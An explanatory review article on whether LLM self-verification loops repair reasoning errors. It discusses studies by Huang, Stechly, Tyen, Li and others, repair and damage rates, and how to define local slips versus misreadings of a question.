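# Does repeated self-checking fix a language model's reasoning errors, or only local slips?

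## What is a self-verification loop, and why expect it to work?

In a self-verification loop, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answers a question, judges its own answer, revises it if it finds fault, and repeats until a stopping rule applies. Loops appeal to developers because they require no retraining, only a few extra instructions to the same model. A common claim is that they reliably fix local slips, such as a wrong multiplication halfway through a calculation, but rarely fix an answer that rests on a misreading of the question. Testing that claim first requires knowing how often a round of checking fixes anything, and researchers have disagreed about that since 2023.

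### The parts of a loop

A model usually works through a reasoning problem in writing, and the written steps that lead to its answer are called a trace. In a self-verification loop, the model generates a trace, judges whether the answer is right, locates the fault if it thinks there is one, revises, and at some point stops. One pass of checking and, if needed, revising is called a round. Designers often merge judging and locating into a single instruction.

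*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model, correcting its answer to a word problem. Christina has invited 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them will not show up. The bags cost $2 each, and GPT-3.5 had to work out the total cost. It subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 guests by 0.75, which discounted the absentees twice and gave $18. The researchers then told it to review its answer and find problems. It recalculated 16 × 3/4 = 12 bags and changed its answer to $24, which is correct.

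In the middle of that run, GPT-3.5 correctly judged that its answer was wrong but misidentified the mistake. It pointed to the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the question. The actual mistake was applying that figure to a number it had already reduced, yet the revised answer was correct.

The same instruction can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another run, the question was how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15 packs instead of 30 days and gave $37.50 as its final answer.

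In both runs, GPT-3.5 had only the question and its own writing to go on. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction, meaning the model gets no outside signal about whether its answer is right. Other loops add an outside signal, such as an error message from running the model's code, a search result or a person's comment. The strongest such signal comes from an oracle, a source that has the right answer. In many experiments, the researchers use the oracle only to decide when to stop, comparing each answer with the answer key and ending the loop at the first match. This help is easy to overlook because the model never sees the key, but it prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the yogurt run, an oracle would have ended the loop at $75.

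### Counting what a round does

A round of self-checking has four possible outcomes. A right answer stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong answer becomes right or stays wrong. Replacing one wrong answer with another counts as staying wrong. The table uses invented counts for 100 questions, 60 of which the model initially answers correctly.

| First answer | Questions | Flagged by the checker | Right after the round | Wrong after the round |
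|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 9 | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The repair rate, R, is the share of wrong answers that a round corrects, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The damage rate, D, is the share of right answers that a round makes wrong, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%.

Recall and specificity describe the checker alone. Recall is the share of wrong answers it flags (20 of 40, or 50%), and specificity is the share of right answers it leaves alone (51 of 60, or 85%). A checker that flags every answer has 100% recall but 0% specificity, so its flags don't help separate wrong answers from right ones. If the model revises only flagged answers, R cannot exceed recall, and D cannot exceed the 15% of right answers that the checker wrongly flags.

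### Why checking looked easier than solving

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer at once. The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, one must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a long search, while checking one only requires looking at each link once. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, states the hypothesis behind self-correction as "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them".

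Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt that the argument applies to language models, because it is about how many steps an algorithm needs. If a language model does something closer to approximately retrieving what it saw in training, a problem that is easy for an algorithm may not be easy for the model.

Two systems from March 2023 gave reason to expect the loop to work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts to have one model write an output, give feedback on it, and rewrite it using the feedback. Each rewriting prompt includes all earlier outputs and feedback. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or when it reaches the round limit, which was at most four in the experiments. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on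 average.

Mathematics contributed almost nothing to that average. The large gains came on tasks such as making a chatbot's reply more engaging or writing a text that includes up to 30 given concepts. On maths word problems, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of the maths cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points, which suggests that the models were weak at judging their own answers. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed runs from maths and code optimisation by hand. In 33% of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model misapplied good feedback.

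*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes a note on what went wrong. The actor reads its last few notes and tries again. Shinn and colleagues reported 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone, and a gain of 20 points on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. On HotPotQA, however, the evaluator compared each attempt with the correct answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had failed. The loop therefore could not turn a right answer into a wrong one, so D was zero by design.

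### What shook the belief

In October 2023 Huang and colleagues reran loops of this kind with and without the oracle. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, using an oracle to decide when to stop raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 84.3% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the oracle, accuracy after two rounds fell to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and 89.0% for GPT-4. It also fell from 91.5% to 90.0% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. They tested GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 problems but the other models on samples of 200, so GPT-4's drop amounts to 13 problems and GPT-4-Turbo's to three.

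Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the prompt's wording, since an instruction to find errors implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral instructions on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. With the mildest, GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.0%, one fewer correct answer than before self-checking, while Llama-2 still fell to 41.5%. None of the wordings they tried improved accuracy.

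The oracle gains also look weaker than they first appear. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, the oracle loop raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would fix half of the wrong answers over two rounds and reach 87.9%, so nearly all of the gain could have come without any reasoning about the mistake.

Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in the Self-Refine task that gives the model up to 30 concepts to include. The first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. With that first prompt, the loop raised coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 81.8% on its first attempt, and the loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

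Stechly and colleagues chose problems for which a simple program can check any answer with certainty. They gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 100 instances from each of four domains and allowed up to 15 rounds. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names obscured. The "sound checker" in the table is the checking program, which here told GPT-4 only whether its answer was right. A fresh attempt is a new solution written without seeing the old one.

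| Domain | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, up to 15 rounds | Sound checker, up to 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's recall | GPT-4's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 89.6% | 79.3% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 93.5% | 4.2% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 99.5% | 2.9% |

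Self-checking did worst on graph colouring, a textbook example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check. GPT-4 caught nearly all of the bad colourings because it rejected nearly everything. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings. Its verdicts in that test were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting all 500 colourings would have been right 76.4% of the time. The loop discarded correct colourings and then reached its round limit with worse ones. Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4's specificity was also highest. The drop in the Game of 24 is two problems and may be noise.

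The column of fresh attempts is the baseline for any claim about repair. With a sound checker to select a correct answer, asking again did about as well as telling the model that its last answer was wrong. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism hardly matters. Their Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion well, because success rose from 60% to 87% when the checker also named the first faulty move, compared with 68% from fresh attempts. In the other domains, more detail made little difference.

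That leaves open which part of the loop fails. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle, including alphabetical sorting and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators marked four of the five sets and agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes were not subtle. Five models then had to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy, and PaLM 2 reached about 25% on its own traces. When the models had to examine every step at greater length, they reported more mistakes in traces that had none.

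Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where the error was. PaLM 2 kept everything before that step, rewrote the step, with up to eight tries at producing something different, and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was chosen at random. The procedure also turned some right answers wrong, between 0 and 11% with the true location and between 7% and 16% with the random one, though most puzzles had only 45 right answers to test.

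Knowing the error's location helps, but "can correct them" overstates the result. On every puzzle, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong after PaLM 2 was given the error's location. These correction rates also don't guarantee a gain. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on their object-tracking puzzle, the procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 99% to 92.8%. This effect determines how many rounds are worth running.

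Locating errors has remained hard for models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that they struggled to identify the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given the reference solution.

Kamoi and colleagues sort the conflicting claims by what information each experiment gave the model. They class Reflexion's use of correct answers as unrealistic, because users don't have those answers, and some of the Self-Refine comparisons as unfair, because the first attempt used a weaker prompt than the revision. Excluding those experiments, they find no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improved them on general tasks. They attribute this mainly to poor feedback, and agree that models can usually act on reliable feedback. They make exceptions for tasks with unusually easy checks, such as lists whose items the model can verify one by one, for loops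 with dependable outside tools, and for models with large-scale training in giving feedback.

All of these experiments except the 2025 study of student solutions used models from 2023 or earlier, which predate today's reasoning models. Reasoning models learn in training to write long traces and often check themselves along the way. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) retested loops on somewhat newer systems and found more favorable results. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a prompted loop called CoVe had an R of 40.8% and a D of 7.5% over three sets of hard questions. RARR, which looks up outside evidence, had an R of 47.1% and a D of 4.5%.

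The choice of baseline still matters. Averaged over the models Tie and colleagues tested, Self-Refine raised GSM8K accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, but a single prompt for step-by-step reasoning reached 92.0%. On MATH, a harder collection, Self-Refine scored 81.8% and the step-by-step prompt 72.6%, so the loop helped there. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tasks and took longer to answer.

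## What is a local slip, and what is a misunderstanding?

Most experiments on self-checking count wrong answers without recording what went wrong. Researchers need that record to test the claim that repeated self-checking fixes local slips but rarely fixes misreadings. Those who do sort errors define the categories differently.

### Three ways to get one question wrong

In one question from the GSM8K test set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell, so she makes $18.

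A local slip is an error in one step that can be fixed by correcting that step and recomputing what follows. For example, a model might set up the right calculation but write 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 and then 8 × 2 = $16. Correcting the 8 to 9 changes the final answer to $18, which is right.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) includes a solution by LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small Meta model from 2023. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 to get 45, subtracted 4 to get 41, and multiplied by $2 to get $82. All four calculations are correct, but nothing in the problem calls for the first multiplication. Hegde classes this as a wrong plan, meaning that the model understood the question but chose the wrong steps.

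A misreading is an error about what the question says or asks. For example, a model might read the three breakfast eggs and the four baking eggs as weekly amounts. It works out 16 × 7 = 112 eggs a week, subtracts 3 and then 4 to get 105, multiplies by $2 to get $210, and divides by seven to get $30 a day. Every step would be right if both amounts were weekly. Wrong plans and misreadings are the non-local errors, which people usually call "misunderstandings".

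A wrong plan is hard to distinguish from a misreading. The $82 solution would be correct if Janet had three ducks that each laid 16 eggs. Almost any trace with sound arithmetic correctly answers some question, so the label depends on whether the model misread the problem as that question. LLaMA's four equations don't show whether it did. A trace that starts by restating the problem gives a labeller more evidence.

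### What makes an error "local"?

People use "local" in three senses. The first depends on the kind of error, so arithmetic errors are local and comprehension errors are not. In the second, an error is local if it is confined to one step of the trace. In the third, an error is local if correcting one step would restore the right answer.

The $16 and $30 solutions each get the same label under all three senses, but other solutions don't. A model might read "$2 each" as "$2 a pair", value the nine eggs at $1 apiece, and answer $9. Another might make a sign error, 16 − 7 = −9, take the negative number to mean that Janet is nine eggs short, and conclude that she sells nothing.

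| Wrong solution | Local by content? | Local by position? | Local by counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, answer $16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 × 3 = 48, then correct arithmetic, answer $82 | No | Yes | Yes, if the extra step goes |
| Three and four eggs taken as weekly amounts, answer $30 | No | No, two subtractions are wrong | No |
| "$2 each" read as "$2 a pair", answer $9 | No | Yes | Yes |
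| 16 − 7 = −9, taken as a shortage, answer $0 | Yes | Only if later steps don't count | Only if the model may write new steps |

The second row doesn't fit the common claim well. Without the multiplication, the remaining operations in the $82 solution give 13, 9 and $18. Hegde's example of a wrong plan is therefore as easy to fix as a slip for anyone who knows which step to remove.

Sorting errors by content also leaves a gap, because some errors involve neither arithmetic nor comprehension. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model calculating how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model subtracts correctly but puts the launch in 1992 instead of 1990, and correcting that one fact fixes the answer.

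Position seems easier to measure, but the result depends on how we treat steps that inherit an error. After 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, the step 8 × 2 = 16 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Under the labelling rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a later step is wrong if it uses an earlier error as a fact to advance the argument, so Janet's slip takes up two steps.

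Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, counted only the segments that introduced an error. They studied competition-maths traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked the invalid segments, and people checked the marking. Of the wrong traces, 43.5% had exactly one invalid segment. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace, and the text after the error tended to be long, coherent and consistent with the mistaken premise. So an error introduced in a single segment can determine nearly everything after it.

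The counterfactual sense is closest to what a repair does, but here the outcome depends on how much of the trace may change. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, use a formal version to define the root cause of a failure. Take a failed trace with steps s₁ to sₙ. Keep everything before step sⱼ, replace sⱼ with another step of similar size, and have the model write all the later steps again. The root cause is step number k, where

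k = min { j : some replacement for sⱼ leads to a correct answer }.

This test is lenient because the model rewrites everything after the replaced step. Suppose the model correctly writes 16 − 3 = 13, then slips and writes 13 − 4 = 8. Replacing the first line with an equally correct one gives the model another try at the second, which it will probably get right. Taken literally, the formula would then identify the correct first line as the root cause. In practice, Zhu, Lai and colleagues limit this problem by comparing the failed trace with a successful one from the same model and testing steps where the two diverge.

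A stricter test is to keep the later operations and recompute only their numbers. The definition of a local slip uses this test, which a person can apply by hand, without rerunning the model. The sign error fails the test because the trace stopped at "nothing to sell", so once −9 is corrected to 9, there is no multiplication to recompute.

Since the three senses conflict, a labeller needs a fixed order of priority. If a solution relies on something that isn't in the question, or answers a different question, the error is a misreading, however few numbers it changes. If the reading is right but the chosen steps would give a wrong answer even if carried out perfectly, the error is a wrong plan. The remaining errors are execution errors, such as a miscalculation, a miscopied number or a misremembered fact. An execution error is a local slip if correcting one step and recomputing the rest gives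 the right answer. One that diverts the later steps, as in the $0 solution, fits none of the labels well and is best reported separately.

Under this ordering, the $9 solution is a misreading and the $82 solution is a wrong plan, although a single edit would fix either one. Cases like these are the best test of the claim. If loops fixed them about as often as they fix arithmetic slips, the size of the edit needed would matter more than whether the model had understood the question.

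### Why the label has to come before the repair

If an error counts as local whenever a recheck fixes it, the claim that rechecking fixes local slips but not misunderstandings is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Probably nobody would defend this definition openly, but a labeller could still apply it in practice. In the gift-bag problem from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 discounted the absent guests twice and then corrected its answer on review. That error is a misreading, or at best a wrong plan. A labeller who knew that the model had fixed it might well call it a slip, which would hide a counterexample to the claim.

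Tests that rely on the model's own retries carry the same risk. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues restarted failed traces from the last valid segment before the error and sampled several continuations. In more than 20% of cases, at least one continuation reached the right answer. This finding is useful because it shows that some of a small model's failures came from unlucky sampling. But defining "local" errors as those that retries can fix would be circular, because misreadings would become local errors with a stronger model or more samples. The root-cause formula in *HPFA* has the same drawback as a definition of "local".

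The labeller should therefore assign labels using the question, the trace and a reference solution, before anyone attempts a repair. Assigning labels without a reference solution is a separate problem.

Researchers can also set the label in advance by inserting the errors themselves. In *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025) altered correct solutions to maths problems by rule, for instance by swapping numbers, changing an operator or deleting a step. They compared these with wrong solutions that small models had produced on their own. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) of 80% on the altered set and 94% on the small models' solutions. Singh and colleagues suggest that an error in a single step leaves fewer signs than one that spreads across several. If so, errors that are local by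 position are harder to notice, which is not what the common claim suggests.

The comparison is weak, though. Only the altered set included correct solutions, so GPT-4o could wrongly flag a correct solution only in that set. Also, two of the six rules, shuffling steps and deleting a step, don't necessarily make any statement in the solution false.

### How researchers have sorted real errors

An early attempt used the counterfactual sense. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues read 50 wrong GSM8K answers from Google's LaMDA 137B and sorted them by the edit needed to correct each reasoning trace.

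- Four (8%) needed only a calculator. One contained 3 × 25 × 8 = 300.
- Eight (16%) needed a different number in an equation. One trace restated correctly that a coach works 15 hours a week for 50 weeks, and then multiplied 15 by 30, her hourly pay.
- Eleven (22%) lacked one step. Kelian has a recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many. The model found 40 for the second recipe and gave 40 as the total for both.
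- The other 27 (54%) needed substantial edits. Almost all of these involved some error in understanding the problem, and eight were also incoherent.

By this count, small edits would have repaired 46% of the wrong traces. LaMDA solved only about 14% of GSM8K problems with step-by-step prompting, so we can infer little about current models from these proportions. *Masked Thought* (2024) still reused four of the categories. It described calculator errors and missing steps as minor, and the other two categories as misunderstandings, either of the question or of earlier steps, that need substantial fixing. That wording treats the size of the edit and the nature of the error as one property. Wei and colleagues had sorted errors only by the edit needed to fix them, and then noticed that large edits and poor understanding usually went together.

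Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, provide a larger and more recent sample. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, on the MATH test set, whose problems range from secondary school to early undergraduate level. They sorted 583 wrong answers by hand into 21 classes within five groups.

| Group | Labels | Largest classes |
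|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Unsuitable theorem (77), invalid inference (57) |
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misread figure or table (69), ignored condition (53) |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 | Wrong calculation (61), wrong algebraic operation (39) |
| Knowledge of concepts | 32 | Misremembered theorem or formula (19), confused concepts (13) |
| Other | 52 | Wrong value copied into the final answer (37), no real error (15) |

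The labels add up to 634 because some answers fall into several classes. Fifteen labels mark cases where the model was right or the answer key was wrong, and the other 619 mark real errors. About 30% of those 619 are for errors in understanding the problem and 22% are for errors in arithmetic or algebra.

Several classes of error are hard to sort into slips, wrong plans and misreadings. Misread figures are the largest class in the understanding group, but Llama 3.3 reads only text and has to reconstruct a MATH figure from the code that draws it. A misread coordinate may change just one number, like the price in the $9 solution.

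Ignored conditions raise the same difficulty. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, a friend owns at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether she packs them in twelves or in thirteens. The model had to find the smallest number she could have. It answered 157, which satisfies the packing conditions but not the minimum of 200. Adding 156 once gives the right answer, 313. The model might have missed the minimum when reading the question, or lost track of it later.

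The logic group is mixed too. In 38 cases the model derived several candidate answers and picked the wrong one, which could be a slip in the last line or a misreading of the question. In 14 it put the wrong values into a suitable formula, which looks more like a slip than a failure of logic. In 12 it mishandled a condition and so chose an unsuitable method, which is somewhere between a misreading and a wrong plan. The 37 copying mistakes are clearly local slips, but they fall outside the arithmetic group.

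These choices change the totals considerably. If misread figures and ignored conditions count as local slips, because one edit might repair them, 63 misreadings remain, or 10% of the real errors. If they count as misreadings, along with wrongly picked answers and mishandled conditions, the total is 235, or 38%. Two studies could therefore observe the same behaviour but report very different repair rates for "misreadings".

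Other taxonomies draw these boundaries differently. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) limits problem misunderstanding to the initial comprehension stage, which would exclude a condition the model read correctly and later forgot. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) separates misinterpreting the prompt from "modeling error", which means translating the problem incorrectly into variables and equations. LLaMA's 16 × 3 could count as either.

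A single label per answer also hides errors that occur together. Besides the four LaMDA traces that needed only a calculator, 34% of the sample combined a calculator error with some other fault. If a model reads "$2 each" as "$2 a pair" and also makes a subtraction error that leaves eight eggs instead of nine, it answers $8. A round that fixes the subtraction changes the answer to $9, which is still wrong, so the repair rate doesn't count the corrected slip.

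An early misreading can keep other errors from appearing. *Scheherazade* (2024) describes a hand-read sample in which GPT-4o's errors were all semantic misunderstandings, while those of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were more varied. The paper suggests that GPT-4o went wrong before it reached the steps where other kinds of error could arise.

Testing the claim requires labelling the errors that remain after checking, as well as those in the first answers. Yoshida and colleagues then added five checking questions to the prompt, aimed at eight of their error classes, including ignored and misinterpreted conditions. On 4,300 MATH problems, the average number of wrong answers fell from 1,111 to 1,079 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 692 to 443 for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model from 2025. They did not label the remaining errors, so we cannot tell whether the improvement came from fewer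 misreadings or fewer slips.

### The first error and the visible one

A label also depends on which error the labeller looks at. In the $82 solution, the most noticeable error is that Janet has 41 eggs left out of 16. The subtraction that gives this number, 45 − 4 = 41, is correct, and the first error is two lines earlier. A labeller who started from the impossible number might record a faulty subtraction and so label a wrong plan as a slip.

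Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, call these two points the origin of an error and its exposure. In one of their examples, a trace about a boy with type 1 diabetes introduces an unsupported causal claim at step 2. The next steps are medically plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug. A checker that compared each step with the steps before it identified step 5 as the error.

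Their own method also tests whether each step supports the next, then rewrites suspect steps to see which rewrite removes the inconsistency. On 225 medical traces with an inserted error, it found the first wrong step in 27% to 42% of cases, depending on the checking model, compared with 12% to 34% for the step-by-step checker. It also rejected more correct traces. Distance makes the task harder, as shown by an arithmetic puzzle of adjustable depth, where both methods scored above 98% with Llama-3.3-70B at the shallowest setting but only 57% and 47% at the deepest.

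*FoE* (2026), a study of reasoning models, distinguishes root errors from descendant errors, which reuse the root's wrong values or assumptions. Fixing a descendant typically doesn't prevent new errors, because the root error is still in the text the model continues from.

Going back to the earliest mistake in the trace can also be wrong, because reasoning models try out ideas and abandon many of them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tracked which steps each conclusion relied on and found that only 14.4% of the erroneous steps in such traces carried through to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, and 6.0% were connected to a correct one.

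*InT* (2026) looks for the first critical error, a factual or logical mistake that disrupts the reasoning and that no later step corrects or disputes. Suppose a model writes 16 × 3 = 48, withdraws it on the next line, subtracts 3 from 16 to get 13, and then writes 13 − 4 = 8. The multiplication is the earlier and stranger mistake, but the wrong answer of $16 comes from 13 − 4 = 8, so the error counts as a local slip.

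## Which kinds of error do loops repair?

A direct test of the common claim would sort a model's wrong answers by kind, run the loop on them, and report the repair rate for each kind. Very few researchers have published such rates. Li (2026) comes close in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* and proposes that loops fix shallow errors but not deep ones.

### Three models and 346 wrong answers

Li selected 500 GSM8K problems that met at least two of three conditions: the question was longer than 100 characters, the reference solution had at least four calculations, and the solution used at least three different operations. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-Chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Li returned each wrong answer to the model that had produced it. In one test, the model had to judge whether the solution was correct. In another,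 it had to check each step and correct any errors, with no hint about where they were. A further test allowed up to three rounds of verifying and solving again.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Repaired in one unaided round | Repaired in up to three rounds | Calculation errors, as share of labelled errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 22% |
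| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% | 37% |

The most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and explains it with an "error depth hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which lie in how they set up the problem or reason about it, while weaker models mostly make calculation errors, which are easy to fix on a second look. The evidence is Li's labeling of the errors, which put 44% of DeepSeek's errors under setup or interpretation and 33% under logic, compared with 25% and 13% for GPT-3.5 and 38% and 25% for Haiku.

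The one-round rates are too uncertain to establish a paradox. DeepSeek repaired five of its 30 errors, and three more repairs would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. Li's 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both other models' rates.

The three-round gap is much too large to be chance, but the rates come from a loop that couldn't be run in practice. Li had the models recheck only answers that the answer key had already shown to be wrong, and reports the best rate reached over the rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often rechecking turns a right answer wrong. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 recheck all of its GSM8K answers, its accuracy fell slightly.

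Li also doesn't compare self-correction with fresh attempts at the same problems, and Haiku's results suggest that this comparison would matter. When asked to judge its answers, Haiku flagged only 15 of the 148 wrong ones, yet it repaired 43 when told to check and correct them. At least 28 of the answers it repaired were therefore ones it had judged correct. Li suggests that such a model may fix errors "accidentally", by solving the problem again without recognising what was wrong.

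Hints about an error's location hurt two of the three models, although one of the paper's headline findings is that they hurt all three. GPT-3.5 fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Haiku from 29.1% to 12.8%, but DeepSeek went from five repairs to eight. The hints were the models' own guesses at the faulty step, so the result doesn't conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding that the true location helps.

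### Does the mix of errors explain the repair rates?

Li reports the mix of error types for each model but not how often each type is repaired. The hypothesis therefore rests on comparing the three models' error mixes with their overall repair rates.

The labels are weak evidence because each model classified its own errors and nobody checked the results by hand, as Li acknowledges. A model that has misread a question may not be able to tell that it did. The number of labels is also unclear. DeepSeek's 44% can't be a share of 30 errors, since 13 of 30 is 43% and 14 of 30 is 47%. Its three percentages match four, three and two errors out of nine. The percentages in the other two columns would fit eight errors each, but they would also fit the full sets of 168 and 148, so the whole comparison could rest on as few as 25 labels.

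If the percentages hold for all 346 errors, though, Haiku and GPT-3.5 must have repaired more than calculation errors. Haiku would have made about 55 calculation errors, but it repaired 90 answers over three rounds, so it must have repaired at least 35 of its other 93 errors, or 38%. GPT-3.5 repaired slightly more errors than the number of calculation errors it would have made. DeepSeek repaired 20% of its errors, and 22% would have been calculation errors, so it may have repaired only calculation errors.

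A milder version of the hypothesis says that loops repair both kinds, but calculation errors more often, and that models differ only in their mix. This version can also be checked. Let c be the three-round repair rate for calculation errors and n the rate for all other errors. GPT-3.5 and Haiku then give two equations:

0.62c + 0.38n = 0.679

0.37c + 0.63n = 0.608

The solution is c ≈ 79% for calculation errors and n ≈ 50% for the others. At these rates, DeepSeek would have repaired about 56% of its mix of errors, or 17 of 30, but it repaired six. The same calculation for one unaided round gives 23% for calculation errors and 32% for the others, which reverses the expected order. Haiku had far fewer calculation errors than GPT-3.5 but repaired slightly more of its answers.

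None of these figures is a usable estimate of a repair rate, given the labels behind them. But they show that the mix of errors can't explain DeepSeek's low rate by itself. Its errors would also have to be harder to fix within each type. That is plausible, because a model that solves 94% of the problems fails mainly on those it finds hardest, while a weaker model also fails on many it would solve on another try.

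Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. Yoshida and colleagues found a few in the MATH test set, and rechecking can't fix a correct answer that the key marks wrong. If ten of Li's 500 problems had wrong keys, they could account for a third of DeepSeek's errors but only 6% of GPT-3.5's.

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. Tie and colleagues found that reasoning models gained little from added loops, which seems to suggest that they do. But a model with few wrong answers can gain only a little accuracy, even if it repairs a good share of them.

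### Repair rates for planted errors

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) gives a rate for each type of error. GPT-4 wrote its 440 short reasoning tasks, 360 of which included a chain of reasoning with one planted error. These errors were split evenly among arithmetic mistakes, logic gaps (where a conclusion doesn't follow from what precedes it) and false premises. Two people checked the labels and answers.

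The loop also ran on GPT-4. It solved each task five times to see whether the answers agreed, rated its confidence in each step, and checked whether each step followed from the last. It used these signals to estimate the type and location of the error, then gave itself an instruction written for that type. It could repeat this for up to three rounds, and it returned to the earlier version if a revision seemed worse.

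This loop repaired 78.3% of arithmetic errors, 65.0% of logic gaps and 54.2% of false premises. The other loops that Wu and colleagues tested also repaired arithmetic errors most often and false premises least often. This order matches the common claim, but the gap is smaller than the claim implies, since GPT-4 repaired more than half of the false premises and left more than a fifth of the arithmetic errors unrepaired.

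However, the categories don't match the claim well. Wu and colleagues' example of a false premise is the assumption that water always boils at 100°C, which ignores altitude. This is a factual error, and a model could make it while interpreting the question correctly.

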